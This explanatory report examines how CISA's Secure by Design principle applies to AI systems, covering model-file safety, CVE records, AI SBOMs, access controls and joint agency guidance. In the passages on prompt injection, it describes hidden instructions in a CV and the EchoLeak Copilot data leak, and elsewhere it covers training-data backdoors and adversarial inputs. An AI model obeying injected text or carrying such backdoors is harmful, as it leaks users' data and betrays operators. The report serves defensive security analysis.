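# CISA's Secure by Design principle applied to AI systems

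## Secure by Design and the claim that AI is software

Secure by Design is the principle that software companies should treat their customers' security as a core business requirement from the first idea for a product until its retirement, instead of selling the product first and fixing it later. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, has promoted the principle since 2023. In August of that year, two CISA staff members argued that artificial intelligence (AI) is a type of software, so the companies that build it have the same duty.

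CISA leads the national effort to reduce risk to the country's digital and physical infrastructure, according to Goldstein and Lord in *CISA Announces Secure by Design Alert Series*. It publishes warnings for defenders and keeps a list of the software flaws that attackers are using. Its Secure by Design advice to software companies is voluntary, but Axios reported in 2023, in *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design*, that observers saw it as a first step towards making companies liable for flaws in their products. The agency's standing has slipped. It was still recovering from major workforce cuts when it published a four-year strategy in October 2026, according to Geller (2026) in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*. A week later, Geller (2026) noted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA had no place in the White House's new group on AI.

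In this report, a maker is the company that builds and sells software or an AI system. An operator is the organisation that installs or runs a system someone else made, such as a hospital that runs a patient-records program it bought. A vulnerability is a product flaw that an attacker can use. A patch is a change that removes a vulnerability from a product customers already have.

### Who pays for insecure software

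Software makers earn money by shipping early and adding features, but operators bear most of the cost of a vulnerability. They have to pay to install the patch and deal with the break-in if they are too slow. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, made this complaint in a February 2023 speech, *Unsafe at Any CPU Speed*. Her examples included a closed school district, a patient diverted to another hospital and a 160-year-old college that shut for good after a ransomware attack. She argued that such harm is hard to measure and easy to accept as normal because it is spread over many victims and many years.

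Easterly compared software with cars. For the first half of the twentieth century, people blamed crashes on bad drivers, much as they now blame a hacked company for failing to install a patch. Today no buyer would accept a car whose seatbelts cost extra. The comparison illustrates well that responsibility can move from user to maker. It supports a voluntary programme less well, because regulation brought about much of the improvement in car safety, as Easterly acknowledged. She also wanted government to use its purchasing power and to shift legal liability onto careless makers.

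Easterly also used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, to show what a maker's choices can do. Apple reported that 95% of iCloud users had turned it on, compared with under 3% of Twitter users and about a quarter of Microsoft's enterprise customers. Easterly credited Apple's decision to make the feature the default. The three companies have different customers and products, so the whole gap can't be attributed to that decision.

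In an April 2023 post, CISA staff gave many reasons why makers had not adopted Secure by Design, including customers' appetite for new features, unvetted third-party components and the need to stay compatible with old products. Economic incentives play a part in all of them. The staff also agreed with critics that the idea is old, since other industries have long practised it as "product quality" or "safety engineering".

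In November 2026, Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, whom DiMolfetta (2026) identifies in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* as the programme's former leaders, started a nonprofit to continue the work. In their announcement, *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (2026), they wrote that the industry's incentives still "reward speed to market over customer safety". They have a new organisation to promote, but they also point to AI tools that are now finding defects that sat in commercial code for years and belong to the same classes that topped the lists two decades ago.

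### Three principles and a growing list of signatories

CISA turned the complaint into guidance on 13 April 2023 with *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), issued with nine other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. The agencies defined Secure by Design products as those built to give reasonable protection against intruders seeking access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. Secure by default, the part of this that customers notice first, means that the product is safe to use as delivered, with little or no configuration and no extra charge for security features.

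CISA and 17 partner agencies published a second edition in October 2023. Wheeler (2023), in *Secure by Design*, compared the two editions and found that the second kept the same themes and structure but was 36 pages long, up from 14. Hundreds of individuals, companies and trade associations had commented on the first edition, and the most common request was for more detail on its three principles.

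The first principle is that makers take ownership of their customers' security outcomes. Success is measured by how safe customers are, not by what the maker has spent or tried. For example, in the second edition CISA and its partners make the maker responsible for fixing the problem of default passwords, either by giving each device its own strong password or by having the administrator set one during installation. The older view blamed the operator for never changing a password that the maker had put on every device. The agencies also want makers to remove whole classes of flaw rather than fix them one at a time. They describe a maker that fixes one place where its program accepts dangerous input, only for attackers to find another route through the code that lacks the fix.

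The next principle is "radical transparency and accountability". One practice is to publish a correct and complete public record for every vulnerability found in a product, with an ID from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme. Each record should also name the type of flaw behind the vulnerability, using a public list called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). With enough such records, outsiders can see which mistakes an industry keeps making. The agencies reject the concern that publication helps attackers, saying that attackers "are doing just fine without such roadmaps". They call the evidence for this overwhelming, though they present none of it at that point. They also warn that CVE records shouldn't be counted against a company, because a maker that searches its own code harder will publish more of them.

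The last principle is to lead from the top. Technical staff can find flaws, but executives decide whether to delay a launch or pay for a rewrite. So the agencies suggest that publicly traded software makers devote a section of their annual reports to Secure by Design, as car companies do for driver and passenger safety. They support the principle mainly by analogy with manufacturing. They quote the quality expert J. M. Juran, who knew of no company that had become a leader in quality without its upper managers personally guiding the effort. That is one expert's experience, and no study of software companies is given to support it.

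The agencies acknowledge that products that are Secure by Design will still have vulnerabilities, although a small number of root causes accounts for a large share of them. Development may cost more, and the savings on maintenance and patching come only in the long run. Smaller makers may struggle with many of the suggestions. Wheeler adds that some suggestions would be impractical for open-source software, particularly when users pay the developers nothing. A small group that gives away an AI model would presumably face the same difficulty.

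The second edition covers AI in one paragraph. The agencies write that some practices may need to be modified for AI, "but the three overarching secure by design principles apply to all AI systems". Three months later, Jonathan Spring of CISA noted in slides for a government workshop, *CISA Presentation for NIST Secure Software Development Workshop for Generative AI* (2024), that the second edition had explicitly brought AI within Secure by Design. Another slide is headed "Generative AI is Software".

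### The argument of August 2023

Spring had made the case for that paragraph before the agencies published it. On 18 August 2023, by MeriTalk's dating, CISA posted a short essay by Spring, a senior technical adviser, and Christine Lai, the agency's AI security lead. Lai and Spring, in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, begin by complaining of the "mysticism" that surrounds talk of AI. Their main argument has four steps:

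1. AI is a type of software system. Machine learning, the kind they chiefly have in mind, processes data and produces predictions, recommendations or decisions by statistical reasoning. This can make it very powerful, but it remains software.
2. Any software system must be Secure by Design. Its maker must treat customers' security as a core business requirement through the whole life of the product, and the product must be safe to use as delivered.
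3. Therefore AI systems must be Secure by Design.
4. This conclusion stands whatever executives, policymakers and academics decide about safe and fair AI, or about guardrails for the most powerful systems.

The fourth step matters in practice because it means AI makers can start checking their code before people agree on what a fair or safe AI system would be. In 2023 there was no such agreement, though many people were trying to reach one. Lai and Spring name ten activities, from design and data management to incident response and retirement, in which AI makers should follow the practices that the software industry already expects. They also make some specific technical demands and give a view on which risks to address first.

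Lai and Spring also support the argument by claiming that security work skipped now becomes expensive later, and that any further guardrails for AI need Secure by Design as a foundation.

Lai and Spring hardly defend the second claim, but an example makes it plausible. Suppose a company adds a filter that blocks a chatbot's dangerous answers. The filter is a program on a server, so an intruder who controls the server can switch it off. Guardrails that are themselves software therefore depend on the security of the systems they run on. The dependence is weaker for a rule about which uses of AI a company will sell, because the company can enforce that rule with a contract. Even a guardrail that needs a secure system can fail for other reasons, as when a perfectly protected filter lets dangerous answers through.

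### The credit card of technical debt

The first supporting claim concerns technical debt, a metaphor Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 for the extra work that moving quickly in software engineering creates later. A team that skips tests or leaves tangled code in place finishes sooner, but its software is harder to change afterwards. Lai and Spring write that AI engineering keeps taking on too much of this debt, that the pressure to adopt AI will make things worse, and that AI is the "high interest credit card" of technical debt.

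They put the phrase in quotation marks because it comes from a group of Google engineers. In a workshop paper, *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*, Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014) warned that teams could build complex systems quickly with machine learning and then face massive maintenance costs. In a longer version published the next year, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues explained that these costs are so high because machine learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code, plus a set of their own.

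One extra problem is entanglement. A model combines many input signals, and a change in one can alter the weight the model gives to all the others. The engineers call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Another problem is dependence on data. Software tools can trace which pieces of code rely on which others, but comparable tools for data were far less common, so a team could build long chains of dependence without noticing. If a model has adapted to a badly calibrated signal, its results may even get worse when another team repairs the signal without notice.

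The Google engineers were writing about maintenance, not attackers, and Lai and Spring borrowed their phrase for security. The borrowing is reasonable up to a point, because neglect of maintenance and neglect of security overlap. When nobody restricts access to a model's output, for instance, other systems start to use it without the owner's knowledge. Sculley and colleagues treat this as a maintenance problem, since any change to the model may then break systems the owner doesn't know about. Access restrictions, an ordinary security measure, would help to prevent it. Still, the engineers don't estimate how much skipped security work costs an AI maker, and they say that technical debt has no strict metric. They also accept that taking on debt is sometimes sound strategy. Lai and Spring's claim that shortcuts are "particularly dangerous" in AI is therefore a plausible extension of the engineers'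 experience, which nobody had yet measured.

### How far the inference goes

Steps 1 to 3 look like a simple syllogism, and they are sound if "Secure by Design" means the duty to put customers' security first. It is hard to see why that duty would not apply to a maker of AI. This reading barely needs the premise that AI is software, since Easterly took the duty from the example of cars.

On the other reading, the claim means that practices that protect software in general will also protect AI. AI being software is a reason to apply those practices to it, but doesn't show that they are enough. A submarine is a type of ship, so a shipyard's ordinary rules about welds and wiring apply to it, but they do not cover diving.

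The inference holds for the ordinary software in an AI system. The system runs on servers, which an intruder can enter through the same flaws as any other server. A model arrives as a file, and a carelessly written program can run an attacker's code when it opens that file. This ordinary software is also most of the system. Sculley and colleagues thought that a mature machine-learning system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which carries data into and out of general-purpose packages. The figures are a rough illustration, but they support Lai and Spring's argument, because a maker who neglects the ordinary code neglects nearly all of the system's code.

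Sculley and colleagues also give the best reason to doubt that ordinary practices are enough. They observe that makers use machine learning exactly where they cannot express the desired behaviour as program logic without relying on outside data. So when a model misbehaves, there may be no faulty line to correct. A maker can retrain it, but if changing anything changes everything, fixing one behaviour may disturb another, and it becomes much harder to promise to remove a whole class of flaw. Sculley and colleagues say that the usual methods for reducing technical debt in code "are not sufficient" for the debts peculiar to machine learning. They were writing about maintenance, in systems such as spam filters and advertising, but the usual methods are probably not sufficient for security either.

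Lai and Spring advise AI engineers to start with existing practices, though some will need additions for AI and others are not yet fully defined. They also concede that problems specific to AI, such as adversarial inputs (data crafted to make a model give a wrong output), remain after a maker has done all the ordinary work.

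## Security practices for AI systems and where they fall short

Lai and Spring ask AI makers for five technical measures. Programs that open model files should resist attempts to run untrusted code, and makers should write them in memory-safe languages. Flaws in AI should get CVE IDs. A software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components in a product, should include models and the data they depend on. Access to a model should be as restricted as access to its training data.

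### Opening a model file safely

A trained model is mostly a huge set of numbers, called weights, which a program loads from a file. Some file formats can also hold instructions. Python's pickle format, for example, rebuilds a saved object by following instructions in the file, so a program that opens a stranger's file may run the stranger's code. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a flaw in Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library. The attack worked while the library was loading the file, before the model produced any output.

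Converting the file to a format that holds only data, or switching to another loading program, removes the risk, according to NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. But makers haven't eliminated the problem. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) examined 295 security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026 and that mention language-model components. They counted 22 cases of the broader flaw, in which a program unsafely rebuilds objects from data it has received.

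A safe file format does not protect against backdoors in the model's weights. Someone who tampers with the training data can teach an image classifier to mislabel any picture that carries a hidden mark. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, warn that such backdoors are nearly invisible to code review, because the malicious behaviour is a statistical pattern in the weights.

Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most errors in which a program writes past the end of the space it has set aside for some data. In a language without this protection, such as C++, an attacker who supplies the data, perhaps as a malformed model file, may be able to use such an error to crash the program or take it over. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) cites an error of this kind in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library.

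It is unclear how many AI flaws memory-safe languages would prevent. None of the ten most frequent weakness types in Shifat and colleagues' advisories is a memory error. But 258 of the advisories concerned packages from the main Python and JavaScript collections, and both languages are already largely memory-safe. The count is therefore weak evidence of how common memory errors are in the fast numerical code underneath, which programmers often write in C++.

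### Public IDs for AI flaws

A CVE ID gives makers, researchers and operators one name for one flaw. Spring and colleagues explained in 2020 that scanning tools look up flaws by ID, and that US civilian agencies usually took an order to patch all "known" vulnerabilities to mean those with IDs. An operator can therefore easily miss a flaw that has no CVE ID.

Spring, who later co-wrote the CISA post, and these colleagues asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received IDs. Ordinary coding errors in machine-learning libraries already received them. Flaws in learning algorithms and trained models were harder cases. A model may have no faulty line of code to replace, so its maker may only be able to mitigate the flaw, making it harder to exploit or less harmful without removing it. The weakness of MD5, an old cryptographic algorithm, has an ID, which is a precedent for giving one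 to something so abstract.

NVIDIA opposes assigning IDs to most model flaws. Anyone with unrestricted access to a model can try to trick or copy it, so an ID would only restate what is true of all models and give operators nothing to repair. NVIDIA would instead assign the ID to the application that exposes the model. It allows one possible exception, for a deliberately poisoned model, because users can identify that particular file and stop using it. The argument is good for weaknesses that all models share, but less convincing when one version of a model has a flaw that the next lacks, since an operator could then act on the ID by upgrading.

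The programme's own rules allow for both views. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, a vulnerability must be exploitable and must harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of something. The organisations that assign IDs must not base a decision solely on the product's use of AI. If they can't reach a clear decision, they should assign an ID. They should also treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, which fits CISA's demand that products be secure by default. However, a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique normally doesn't count as a vulnerability, so a new phrase that gets past a filter for malicious prompts would usually get no ID.

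Another rule covers products that inherit a flaw from something they use. If there is a secure way to use it, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own ID. Otherwise, a single ID covers them all. How this rule applies to AI depends on whether an application can use an imperfect model securely.

So far the programme has focused mostly on applications. In October 2025 the CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft playbook on unsafe model files and prompt injection, which is text in a language model's input that the model wrongly treats as instructions. The working group behind the draft told the board that most issues arise in applications of models. Prompt injection also has its own entry in the CWE list of weakness types. GCVE's *CWE-1427* gives an example from GitLab, a platform for software projects, where an attacker could use prompt injection to obtain the contents of a private issue.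 GCVE shows that organisations were still publishing new records under that entry in October 2026.

A flaw gets a CVE ID only if someone reports it and someone accepts the report. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's work on vulnerability response, said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic should be better represented in the CVE programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The programme also has more work because people now use AI to find flaws in all kinds of software. At a forum in July 2026, participants told the CVE Program (2026) that the extra reports were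 adding to the workload at every stage, including the assignment of IDs.

### Listing models and data

When someone discovers a flaw in a shared component, an operator can search its SBOMs to find which of its products contain that component. An SBOM that covers AI would let a hospital that learns someone has poisoned a public dataset find which of its products used that dataset.

Governments have taken up this demand. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes it from the CISA post and points to similar support from the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, in a 2025 vision statement and in guidelines published in May 2026. Italy and Germany led the work on the guidelines (G7, 2026), which set out minimum elements for an AI SBOM. According to CyberMaterial's *CISA releases AI SBOM guidance*, these include models, datasets, software components, providers,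 licences and dependencies.

CISA wants makers to use the AI SBOM elements alongside the general ones because AI systems are still software systems, according to TechInformed's *CISA G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* (2026). This was also the argument in 2023. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated the general elements on 29 July 2026. Australia's ASD's ACSC (2026), one of the co-authoring agencies, says that AI may require additional elements but that any effort should start with the general ones.

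The G7 guidance is voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that parallel obligations under the European Union's AI Act will be binding once they take effect. The G7 guidance may also change soon, as France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects it to be adapted as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

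Even with a complete list, the hospital would know only which products used the poisoned dataset, not whether a given model had learned the bad behaviour. And if nobody has discovered the poisoning, the SBOM will name the dataset without a warning. Verma and Patel count SBOMs among the tools that backdoors in weights can evade.

### Restricting access to the model

An attacker who sends a model many carefully chosen queries may be able to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or get the model to reproduce memorised passages. Lai and Spring conclude that a "risk-neutral" security policy would restrict access to a model as tightly as access to its training data. Under such a policy, if a hospital trained a model on patient records, only staff allowed to read those records could query the model.

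The rule works for an internal tool, but not in that form for a public chatbot, because the maker wants strangers to use it. The maker would have to reverse it and train the model only on data it would be willing to disclose. NVIDIA suggests two weaker protections, monitoring queries and using differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the model.

The rule also leaves out data that a model reads after training. Office assistants now search email and documents to answer questions, so a model can disclose secrets even if its training data contained none. Of the 100 advisories that Shifat and colleagues examined more closely, 17 involved disclosure of sensitive information. That category covers any confidential data, so the figure doesn't show how often training data leaks.

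### Which risks come first

Lai and Spring expect adversarial inputs to remain after this work, and these inputs can be hard to spot. An attacker can alter an image of a stop sign so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a model mistakes it for a speed limit sign. Such inputs can make a car behave incorrectly or hide an object from security-camera software.

Lai and Spring argue that flaws specific to AI are "primarily important" if the rest of the system is secure. An attacker who crafts an adversarial input wants to change the model's output, but could also do that by breaking into the computer that runs the model, and attackers already have well-established ways to break into computers. A maker with limited time should therefore start with the ordinary security flaws.

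Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications, is a good example of this. Before version 1.3.0, anyone who could reach a Langflow server over the network could run code on it without logging in or having to fool a model. The CVE Program's record, *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), classifies the weakness as missing authentication and rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10.

On 5 May 2025 CISA added the Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. Federal agencies had until 26 May to update Langflow, apply other protections or stop using it, according to Daily Security Review's *Langflow RCE Flaw Actively Exploited* (2025). In early April at least 500 Langflow installations were reachable from the internet. CISA has since given agencies a directive on which vulnerabilities to fix first and urged private organisations to follow it, Cybersecurity Dive reported in August 2026.

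Ordinary flaws are also more common in published records of AI-related vulnerabilities, which is another reason to start with them. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. About 2,000 of them (1.57%) were relevant to AI. Ordinary flaws in the AI supply chain made up about two thirds of these (1.05% of all records), and attacks on the AI itself made up the rest (0.52%).

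Ma and colleagues collected a smaller set of 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components, and five researchers sorted them by hand, tracing how an attack on each would work. Only 116 concerned systems built around language models. In 41 of those, the model had to play a part in the attack, for example by writing the harmful code that another program then ran. The other 75 were ordinary flaws, so the ratio of ordinary flaws to those involving the model is again close to two to one, although the two studies define their categories differently.

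The rarer flaws can be very serious. Ma and colleagues found that 51.2% of the 41 were rated "critical" in severity, a larger share than in any of their comparison groups. Shifat and colleagues add that the two kinds of flaw often occur together. They found no new type of coding weakness in their advisories, but prompt injection played a part in 18 of the 100 they read closely, often as the first step towards exploiting an ordinary weakness such as command injection.

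All three studies count public records, not attacks or damage. They probably miss many flaws in models, since more than a third of AI companies have no channel for reporting them and the CVE rules exclude most ways to bypass a filter. The counts are good evidence that AI makers still have plenty of ordinary flaws to fix, but weaker evidence that the flaws specific to AI can wait.

### When the model's input is the way in

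Lai and Spring assume that the attacker can choose between fooling the model and breaking into its host. Often the attacker has no such choice, since the host may be well defended while the model processes text from anyone.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's own files and messages, had a flaw of this kind. Without breaking into Microsoft's servers, an outsider could put hostile text where Copilot would read it, and Copilot might then disclose private information. Security researchers at Aim Labs reported the problem in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by June (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). CISA's assessment, reproduced by GCVE (2025), lists exploitation of the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) as "none", whereas attackers did use the Langflow flaw.

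Langflow's weakness was a missing login check, a flaw familiar to web programmers. Microsoft's was a form of injection. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the label for Microsoft's flaw changed in February 2026 from command injection to a more general injection category. Neither label is the CWE entry for prompt injection, so anyone who counts prompt injection flaws by that entry alone will miss one of the best-known cases.

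The repairs also reached users differently. Langflow's developers could publish a new version, but each operator had to install it. Copilot runs only as a hosted service, as the tag in Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* indicates, so Microsoft could repair it for every customer at once. In this respect, the Copilot repair is closer to what CISA wants because the maker bore the burden.

Neither repair removed a whole class of flaw. The Langflow update required a login, but the researchers who found the flaw warned that it didn't properly isolate the code that users run. Developers know how to eliminate missing login checks by making every sensitive function require a login unless someone deliberately opens it. Microsoft had no comparable remedy, and Willison had already seen the same pattern of attack in a dozen different products.

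### Why prompt injection is harder to remove

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) once suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous because it makes the problem look fixable.

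SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A poorly written website inserts a visitor's words directly into a command, and if those words look like SQL, the database runs them. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the visitor's words separately, so the database never treats the words as a command. A software maker that uses such queries everywhere has removed this class of flaw.

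Language models do not separate instructions from data. A model receives both as one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve it. The model may follow that instruction. Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to give priority to the recruiter's instructions, or try to detect hostile text. These methods make an attack harder, but none creates a firm boundary. David C therefore thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection will never be fully preventable the way SQL injection is.

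This is a serious objection to treating prompt injection as one more input error. Lai and Spring partly anticipated it when they wrote that adversarial inputs are "practically different" from ordinary failures to check input, even if the two are conceptually similar. But it applies to current language models, and a future design might separate data from instructions. It also leaves open how rare successful attacks could become.

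David C proposes limiting what a fooled model can do. He compares the model to a deputy with more authority than the person who tricks it, and he wants fixed rules in ordinary code to constrain the deputy's actions. One rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. If a stranger isn't allowed to search the company's files, a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. He also advises makers to log the model's activity, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may be visible.

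Willison describes a dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. A maker can block this kind of data theft by removing any one of the three, even if the model is still easy to fool. Doing so makes the product less useful, since people buy an office assistant largely because it can read incoming messages and internal files together.

Ordinary code can help secure AI systems. In 20 of the 41 flaws that Ma and colleagues studied, a program ran code or expressions that the model had generated, and its developers could have blocked them or isolated them from the rest of the system. Good repairs are hard to write, though. When Ma and colleagues had AI repair tools attempt the flaws in their dataset, on average 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. The tools ran on models such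 as GPT-5.2-Codex, and newer models may do better.

Some risk will remain after all these measures. David C writes that if a system can't tolerate that risk, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

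## How the principle entered CISA's AI guidance

By the end of November 2023, three months after Lai and Spring's post, agencies from 18 countries had endorsed guidelines that urged AI makers to follow Secure by Design. The guidelines were joint guidance, which is non-binding advice that CISA publishes with other agencies. Most of CISA's later advice on AI took the same form.

### The 2023 Guidelines

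The UK's NCSC led the work on the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, published on 27 November 2023. It developed them with CISA and 21 other agencies and ministries, according to NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. The participating countries included every G7 member, as well as Chile, Israel, Nigeria and Singapore, but not China. An agency's endorsement gives such a document authority but does not make it law in that agency's country.

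The Australian Signals Directorate's edition of the guidelines (2023) lists 16 organisations that contributed, including Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir, Scale AI and several universities and research institutes. Amazon and Meta are not on the list. The companies' involvement probably made the advice more practical, but it also gave them a chance to soften advice about their own conduct. The agencies don't record who suggested what, and contributing did not commit a company to following the guidelines.

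The agencies urge makers to follow CISA's three Secure by Design principles, and an NCSC blog post by Claire W, *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, called Secure by Design "the key principle" behind the guidelines. The agencies accept that following Secure by Design takes significant resources throughout a system's life. They say this will prevent costly redesigns later but, like Lai and Spring, do not estimate the saving.

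### From principle to instruction

The guidelines have four stages: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The agencies don't match individual instructions to principles, but most of the connections are clear.

At the design stage, makers should turn off a system's riskier capabilities by default, explain them to users, and let users opt in. For example, an email assistant might be able to draft messages but not send them until the user turns sending on. The maker thereby takes ownership of its customers' security, as it does when it ships a device without a shared default password.

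During development, the agencies say, makers should document where the training data came from, what the model is for and how it might fail. They say these records support transparency and accountability, which is CISA's second principle. But they don't ask makers to publish the records, and a customer who never sees them gains little. The agencies also tell makers to keep track of technical debt at this stage, citing the same Google paper that Lai and Spring quoted.

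The deployment instruction closest to CISA's wording is that makers should provide good audit logs at no extra charge. CISA's definition of secure by default likewise rules out extra charges for security features. Audit logs record who used a system and what the system did. A hospital investigating a break-in needs them to find out which records the intruder reached.

Once a system is in use, makers should deliver updates automatically by default, so operators don't have to install patches themselves. For AI, the agencies warn that a change to the data, the model or the prompts can alter how the system behaves. Makers should therefore treat a major update like a new version and help customers evaluate it, for instance by letting them try it early. This caution is sensible because changes in one part of a model affect the rest. But it leaves customers with some of the work, since they have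 to check that the updated system still does its job.

The third principle, leadership from the top, barely appears in the four stages. The agencies want senior leaders to understand the threats to AI, but they don't repeat the earlier suggestion that companies report on Secure by Design to their shareholders.

### Responsibility down the supply chain

Several companies often contribute to one AI product. Suppose a hospital buys an appointment assistant from a software company, which rents the underlying model from an AI company. The hospital can't inspect the model, and the software company may know little more about it. The agencies reason that users in this position usually lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risks, so makers of AI components should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain.

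In this example, the AI company should build in whatever protections it can and make the most secure setting the default. If risks remain, it should explain how to use the model securely and what risks the software company and its customers are accepting. The AI company can't eliminate the risk of prompt injection, so it should warn the software company, which should limit what the assistant can do and pass the warning on to the hospital.

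In *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine interprets the guidelines as giving developers primary responsibility instead of pushing it down to users. That is a fair summary of the intention, but the duty to warn gives developers a way to avoid that responsibility. A developer could declare a long list of risks impossible to mitigate and leave its customers to cope with them. The agencies set no test for when a risk counts as impossible to mitigate. They also have no penalty to impose, so "responsibility" here describes the conduct they expect and creates no legal liability.

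The agencies wrote mainly for makers that, like the software company in the example, build on a model someone else hosts. That company relies on the AI company's warnings and is responsible for giving the hospital its own.

### CISA's roadmap and staff posts

Earlier in November 2023, CISA (2023) wrote in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* that AI makers "must follow secure by design principles", though the word "must" had no legal force. Most of the tasks in the Roadmap were for CISA itself, which committed to bring AI into its Secure by Design programme, check that SBOM tools covered AI, and test the usual disclosure process on an AI vulnerability.

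CISA planned to measure one part of this work, on protecting infrastructure from malicious uses of AI, by counting publications and engagements. Under its first Secure by Design principle, however, makers should judge success by how safe their customers are. CISA acknowledged that good measures of effectiveness were hard to find. It had aligned the Roadmap with President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. CISA has since archived the Roadmap.

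CISA staff then applied the principle to models whose weights anyone can download. In the 2024 post *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, Cable and Black distinguish harms that the person running a model intends from harms that person wants to avoid. Someone who wants to produce abusive images will often get around a model's protections. A power company that runs a model wants it to be secure, so it is more likely to leave the developer's protections in place. Secure by Design is therefore more useful against the second kind of harm.

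Cable and Black ask developers to train open models on public data, or in a way that outsiders can verify, so that others can look for backdoors. They say developers who release the weights but withhold the data have a responsibility to ensure that the model's outputs are "safe, secure, and trustworthy". These requests are reasonable, but no developer can fully ensure such outputs with current methods. Cable and Black also partly address the worry that unpaid developers can't afford Secure by Design. They write that companies that build products on open-source software should contribute to its upkeep, and that the same applies to open models.

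Another staff post, Spring and Bawa's *AI Red Teaming*, covers red teaming, in which testers probe a system for ways to make it fail. Baksh (2024), in *CISA urges use of traditional software evaluation framework for ‘red-teaming’ AI*, dates the post to 26 November 2024. Spring and Bawa begin with CISA's role in promoting Secure by Design and place the duty to test on AI developers. They treat red teaming as one part of AI testing, and AI testing as one part of software testing, which has been practiced for more than four decades.

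They argue that three traits said to set AI apart are also found in other software. Other software can endanger people, as the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine did in the 1980s, when its faulty software led to several deaths. The software in a car's brakes also has to cope with unfamiliar situations. Ordinary software can be unpredictable too, because some flaws appear only when operations happen to run in a particular order.

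The last reply is the weakest. Spring and Bawa support it with Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. But engineers can still prove facts about particular programs, and the theorem does not make programs random. The comparison also works better for finding failures than for repairing them, since a model that fails may contain no faulty line to correct.

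### Advice for organisations that run AI

In April 2024 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with CISA and five other agencies. The guidance assigns most of the work to organisations that run AI systems someone else developed. It advises them to inspect an imported model in an isolated environment before using it, restrict access to its weights, and run a full evaluation before switching to a new version. It covers systems on an operator's own premises or in a private cloud, but not a company's use of a chatbot hosted by its maker.

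The agencies write that because AI systems are software systems, operators "should prefer systems that are secure by design". They give no label or test for recognising such systems, but they do tell operators to require a threat model from the main developer, describing who might attack the system and how. A large operator could make this a condition of purchase, but a small clinic has little power to demand anything from a major AI company.

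The agencies also tell operators to apply Secure by Design principles to the architecture around the AI system. CISA had created the principles for makers, but here the agencies add them to the customer's tasks. The advice is sound, since a careless installation can expose even a well-built product, but it does not move work from customers to makers.

The NSA, CISA and their partners followed this in May 2025 with advice about data, again mainly for organisations that use AI. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) advises them to track where data came from, to use digital signatures that reveal tampering, and to watch for data drift, a gradual change in incoming data that can make a model less accurate. It has less advice for makers, but it recommends that the developer of a model that others build on be able to certify that its training data contained no known compromised data. Like an SBOM, such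 a certificate would not cover poisoning that nobody has discovered.

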